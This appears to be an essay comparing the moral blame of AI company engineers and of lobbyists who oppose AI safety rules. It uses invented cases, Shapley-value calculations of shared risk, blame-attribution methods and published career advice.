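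A defeated rule may be hard to revive, because legislators move on to other subjects and campaigners run out of money, but some defeated proposals do pass later. In a study of local votes on preserving land, *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that municipalities that narrowly rejected a proposal went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average, some of which passed. California likewise passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The delay still matters, because a safety rule that passes after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

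Technical work can be even harder to undo. Once a company has published a model's trained parameters, it can't recall the copies. A legislature, however, can pass a bill it rejected last year, unless a long ban on new laws stops it.

Lobbying can also reduce the public's power to govern, for example by securing a ban on state laws, but an honest argument against one bill leaves the legislature as free as before. Engineers can weaken public control too. If a company releases a new model every few months and a legislature needs two years to pass a law, the law may be out of date before it applies. Engineers who speed up releases make this worse, though they probably don't mean to.

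### Why building might be worse

Engineers as a group are necessary for a dangerous model to exist, but a single engineer rarely is. Even a company's whole technical staff may not be necessary if a rival is about to build the same thing. Engineers can also point to the good their models do. If a model helps discover a drug, its builders deserve some credit, but a lobbyist deserves some only if the rule she fought would have delayed the discovery.

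Other people's free choices separate both the engineer and the lobbyist from the harm. Executives decide whether to release the engineer's model, and criminals decide whether to misuse it. The lobbyist's influence depends on those decisions and also on legislators, who can reject her argument. This usually puts her a little further from the harm than the engineer, but not if she misled the legislators.

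Lobbying often fails, as it did with the moratorium on state AI laws, but so does research. Baumgartner and colleagues found that people who defend existing policy usually keep it, so a lobbyist trying to block a new safety rule can't assume she will lose.

Engineers have far more bargaining power than most lobbyists. According to 80,000 Hours, Sam Altman regained control of OpenAI after the board dismissed him in 2023 and employees threatened to leave. In February 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

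That July, staff from several developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their support gives the statement more weight, but it also makes it weaker evidence that ordinary engineers can get a reluctant employer to act. OpenAI's staff did so in 2023, but to bring back a chief executive rather than to demand more caution.

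A single engineer has little of this power. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each thinks, correctly, that his own restraint would achieve nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that the fishermen are still quite blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but hardly at all if they had no way of communicating. AI engineers can communicate easily, and the two letters show that they can act together across companies. An engineer therefore can't excuse himself just by saying that his own resignation would change nothing.

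But failing to use bargaining power is different from building something dangerous. If a programmer who maintains the company's payroll software refuses his colleagues' request to join a protest, they may blame him, but he has not built the model. Engineers' bargaining power is thus a reason to expect more of them, and only indirectly a reason to think their ordinary work is worse than lobbying.

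Engineers and lobbyists can both say that the company would have hired somebody else. 80,000 Hours considers this a weak excuse for two reasons. The person who got the offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate would have, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent.

### Three pairs

Hugo trains larger models at an AI company, and Lena lobbies for the same company. Both expect the next model to put many lives at risk, think a proposed safety rule would reduce the danger, and carry on because the pay is good. They have the same knowledge and motive, so Lepora and Goodin's factors would distinguish them mainly by how much each contributes.

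But Lena's job also leads her to deceive legislators, which is a second wrong. She can't realistically admit that she expects people to die while asking legislators to vote against the rule, so she has to hide what she thinks. Hugo can write code without deceiving anyone. He can even support the rule publicly, as fifteen OpenAI employees supported SB 1047 while their company opposed it. That wouldn't excuse his work, but it might do some good, and Lena can't do the same while her job is to argue against the rule. If they contribute about equally to the risk, Lena is therefore more to blame.

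Now suppose that Lena has read the company's test reports, talked to the rule's supporters and concluded that the rule would take engineers away from testing to fill in forms. Hugo has skipped a safety test to meet a deadline and told nobody. Lena turns out to be wrong about the rule, and her campaign adds 0.04 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, while Hugo's skipped test adds 0.01. Lena has added four times as much risk, but Hugo deserves much more blame because he ignored a danger that it was his job to check for, while she did what a careful person would do with the evidence.

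The third pair is Lena and Nadia, who tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Nadia finds that the latest model can't help an amateur build a weapon, and she reports this honestly. Lena shows legislators the report as proof that the company already tests its models, and argues that no law is therefore needed.

Suppose the rule had a 40 per cent chance of failing before any of this, and the risk of a catastrophe was 1 per cent without the rule and 0.6 per cent with it, which makes 0.76 per cent overall. Nadia's tests cut the risk without the rule to 0.9 per cent. They leave the risk with the rule unchanged, because the rule would have required the same tests. By themselves, they would bring the overall risk down to

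(0.4 × 0.9%) + (0.6 × 0.6%) = 0.72%.

If Lena's use of the report then increases the rule's chance of failure to 50 per cent, the overall risk rises to 0.75 per cent. The lobbying cancels three quarters of the benefit of Nadia's work, but people are still slightly safer than without her tests. If the lobbying raised the chance of failure above about 53 per cent, they would be less safe than without the tests.

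Nadia isn't to blame for Lena's bad inference. A clean result for one model gives legislators no evidence about the next one, or about companies that test less carefully. Nadia can state these limits in her report, but like the hydrologist at the mining company, she should object if she learns that the lobbyists are leaving them out. Good tests can also help Hugo. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against taking jobs at AI companies, warns that developers can use tests of dangerous capabilities as targets for improving a product's performance.

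### Dividing up the risk

People disagree partly about how much risk each group adds. Measuring this by how much lower the risk would be if each group had stopped counts some of the risk twice. In the same invented figures, the risk is 1 per cent without the rule, 0.6 per cent with it and zero without the technology. The risk would have been 1 percentage point lower if the engineers had stopped work, and 0.4 points lower if the lobbyists had stopped and the rule had passed. The two reductions add up to 1.4 points, although the total risk is only 1 per cent.

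The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids this. It is the amount by which a participant changes the total when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. The participants' shares always add up to the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Neither made a difference by himself, because the other would still have invented it, but each has a Shapley value of half.

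In this comparison, the engineers count as one participant and the lobbyists as another. In the first hypothetical case, the rule fails with lobbying and passes without it. In the second, lobbying only raises the rule's chance of failing from 40 to 50 per cent. All the figures in the table are percentage points of risk, and the last row divides each group's share equally among its members, who are 500 engineers or 10 lobbyists.

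| | Engineers, if lobbying decides | Lobbyists, if lobbying decides | Engineers, if lobbying shifts the odds | Lobbyists, if lobbying shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers join first | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Lobbyists join first | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Share per person | 0.0016 | 0.02 | 0.00156 | 0.002 |

The lobbyists add nothing when they join first, because there is no dangerous technology yet for a rule to control. If lobbying decides whether the rule passes, each lobbyist's share is still 12.5 times as large as each engineer's, because so few lobbyists split their group's 0.2 points. If lobbying only changes the probability that the rule passes, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The smaller ratio probably fits most campaigns better, because lobbyists seldom decide alone whether a bill passes.

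The ratios also depend on who counts as a participant. Sempere shows this with a vaccination programme, where a government's share changes if it is counted as ten separate agencies. Suppose lobbying decides the rule's fate, but each of the 510 people counts separately and the work needs all of them. Each engineer's share is then about 0.0020 points and each lobbyist's about 0.0008, so the engineer's is two and a half times as large. No company needs all 500 of its engineers, but the example shows how much the 12.5 ratio depends on treating each group as a unit.

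The table also omits the legislature. If the rule fails only when the lobbyists ask for that and the legislators agree, the legislature becomes a third participant. The lobbyists' share then falls from 0.2 to about 0.13 points, the legislature's share is also about 0.13, and the engineers' is 0.73.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes another method, average participation, which gives a different answer. For every possible set of participants, it calculates how much better things would have gone if that set had acted differently, and divides the improvement equally among the members who could have affected the result. It then averages over all the sets. If lobbying decides the rule's fate, the engineers get 0.5 points and the lobbyists 0.3, leaving 0.2 of the risk unassigned. Average participation can assign less than the full risk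 but never more, whereas the Shapley value always assigns all of it. Neither method is simply correct, and a change of method can raise a lobbyist's share from 0.2 to 0.3 even though the lobbyist's conduct is the same.

### How rival developers change the shares

Suppose a second company would build the same technology, and either company alone would create the whole risk. Lobbying again determines whether the rule takes effect. Each company's engineers together now get about 0.37 points, and the lobbyists together get 0.27. The first company's engineers have less than half their earlier share because the risk would exist without them, while the lobbyists' share has grown because the rule would have covered both companies. With 500 engineers at each company, a lobbyist's share is about 36 times an engineer's.

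The engineers' work can still be harmful even if a rival would have done it anyway. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy the language model GPT-2 and release it, where the first release does all the damage. If we count only the difference each person makes, nobody did any harm, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value instead assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

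Rivals can also add risks of their own. Suppose two companies' models each separately create a 1 per cent risk, which the rule would reduce to 0.6 per cent. Without the rule, the total risk is about 2 points. Each company's engineers still have a share of 0.8 points, but the lobbyists' share doubles to 0.4, and each lobbyist's share is 25 times as large as each engineer's. This is the best numerical support for the claim that lobbying is worse because it removes a check on every developer. But if the second company also has ten lobbyists on the same campaign, each lobbyist's share is halved.

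### Why a share of risk is not a share of blame

The calculation leaves out what people knew, what they intended, whether they were honest and what they would have lost by refusing. A lobbyist who had read an alarming test report gets the same Shapley value as one who had no way of finding out about it. If the rule would have backfired and raised the risk to 1.2 per cent, lobbyists who stopped it would have a share of minus 0.1 points, even if they thought the rule would save lives and opposed it only to protect profits.

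Friedenberg and Halpern assess a group's blame before dividing it among the members. They estimate how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the members had coordinated. This estimate can be based on a member's own beliefs or on those that society thinks she should have had. They then reduce the result if coordinating would have been burdensome, and use the Shapley value to divide what remains.

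In their main example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that everyone agrees should pass. The bill needs four votes, but five members vote no. Two of those five have the same beliefs about their colleagues, but one would have lost four times as much as the other by switching her vote. Her degree of blame is about 0.07, and the other's is 0.12. By the same reasoning, an engineer who could easily move to a safer project would deserve more blame than a lobbyist who would lose her only income by refusing an assignment, all else being equal.

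Even this method assumes that all of a group's blame belongs to its members in definite shares. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an objection by the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour depends on how the ingredients combine, so it can't be divided into separate contributions from each one.

The extra 0.4 points of risk in the example exist only because a dangerous model is combined with a missing rule, and the Shapley value splits that risk equally between the engineers and the lobbyists. An equal split is a reasonable accounting convention, but a poor guide to blame if the engineers built the model carefully and the lobbyists lied to get rid of the rule.

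### Which jobs at AI companies are easier to defend

Published career advice mostly distinguishes jobs by whether they increase or reduce danger. In its August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours favoured safety research, information security, work on a company's own safety policies, and some governance and advocacy jobs. It recommended avoiding work on more powerful models, as well as jobs in sales, marketing, communications and other business functions, unless the applicant had great confidence in the company's leadership. Under this advice, a policy employee has a better job than an engineer who trains larger models if the employee campaigns for a good safety rule, but not if they campaign against it.

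80,000 Hours thinks that governance staff often do useful work, but warns that they have a conflict of interest because they help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors. Safety researchers face less of this conflict because customers want reliable models, so their work often serves both the company and the public. A strict safety rule may force the company to do things it would rather not do, so it has less reason to pay people to ask for one. Companies sometimes support safety rules anyway, as Anthropic did with SB 53 and OpenAI did with the Illinois audit law. An applicant for a policy job can still ask which rules the company has supported that would cost it money.

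*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further, arguing that even safety researchers at the leading companies do more harm than good. It also objects that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs that looked like policy lobbying or engineering support. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings, for a software engineer, after an emailed complaint. If this view is right, Nadia's job is also hard to defend, and the important choice is whether to work for such a company at all.

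Carlsmith rejects that conclusion in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He is a philosopher who left a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, but he cares more about whether his own work there would do good. By that standard, someone who protects dangerous models from theft at a reckless company may have a defensible job, while a lobbyist who fights a good rule for a careful company may not.

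Judging the job separately from the company ignores the support an employee gives just by working there. Carlsmith worries that outsiders will trust a company too much because people concerned about safety have joined it, and he published his reservations partly for that reason. He wrote that he might have pushed harder for AI regulation than Anthropic has. A lobbyist has much less freedom to voice such disagreement, because a representative who told legislators that she disagreed with her company would be of little use to them and even less to her employer.

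Some people take a harmful job now in order to do good later. The expert who counted NeurIPS authors thought one more capabilities researcher would make little difference, while the job's skills and contacts could make that researcher much more useful to AI safety. 80,000 Hours doesn't completely reject this reasoning, but is wary of it because it can justify almost anything. The reasoning is weaker for lobbyists, because there are so few of them that each may make a noticeable difference. They can also learn how legislation works in a legislator's office or at a nonprofit, without opposing a rule they think would save lives.

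### When each is worse

In the example with one company and a shift in the odds, a lobbyist and an engineer have equal shares of the risk if the campaign raises the rule's chance of failing by about 8 percentage points. With a shift of 13 points, like the one Meng and Rode estimated for the climate bill, each lobbyist's share would be about 1.7 times each engineer's. The lobbyist's share also depends on how much the rule would reduce the risk. If the rule would reduce it only from 1 to 0.95 per cent, and the campaign shifts the odds by 10 points, each engineer's share is nearly eight times each lobbyist's.

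A lobbyist tends to add more risk than an engineer if the rule is effective, the vote is close and the campaign is small. This is especially likely when the company has rivals, because any one company's engineers then matter less and an industry-wide rule matters more. If the engineer has good reason to think his model is safe, the lobbyist also does the greater wrong when she expects harm and hides this from legislators, or when she seeks a long ban on laws that nobody has written yet.

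An engineer tends to add more risk than a lobbyist if the rule she opposes would have achieved little, if legislators had already made up their minds, or if he makes possible a dangerous system that no rival was about to build. He does the greater wrong if he takes reckless risks, or carries on despite expecting serious harm, while the lobbyist has checked the evidence and argues honestly against a rule she thinks is bad. His position is worse still if the company publishes the model's parameters, because no later law can recall them.

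Senior executives often direct both kinds of work. A chief executive decides how quickly to build a new model and which safety rules to fight. If she expects the model to be dangerous, opposes the rule that would have made her test it, and then releases it untested, she is responsible for both the building and the lobbying, usually more so than any one engineer or lobbyist who works for her.
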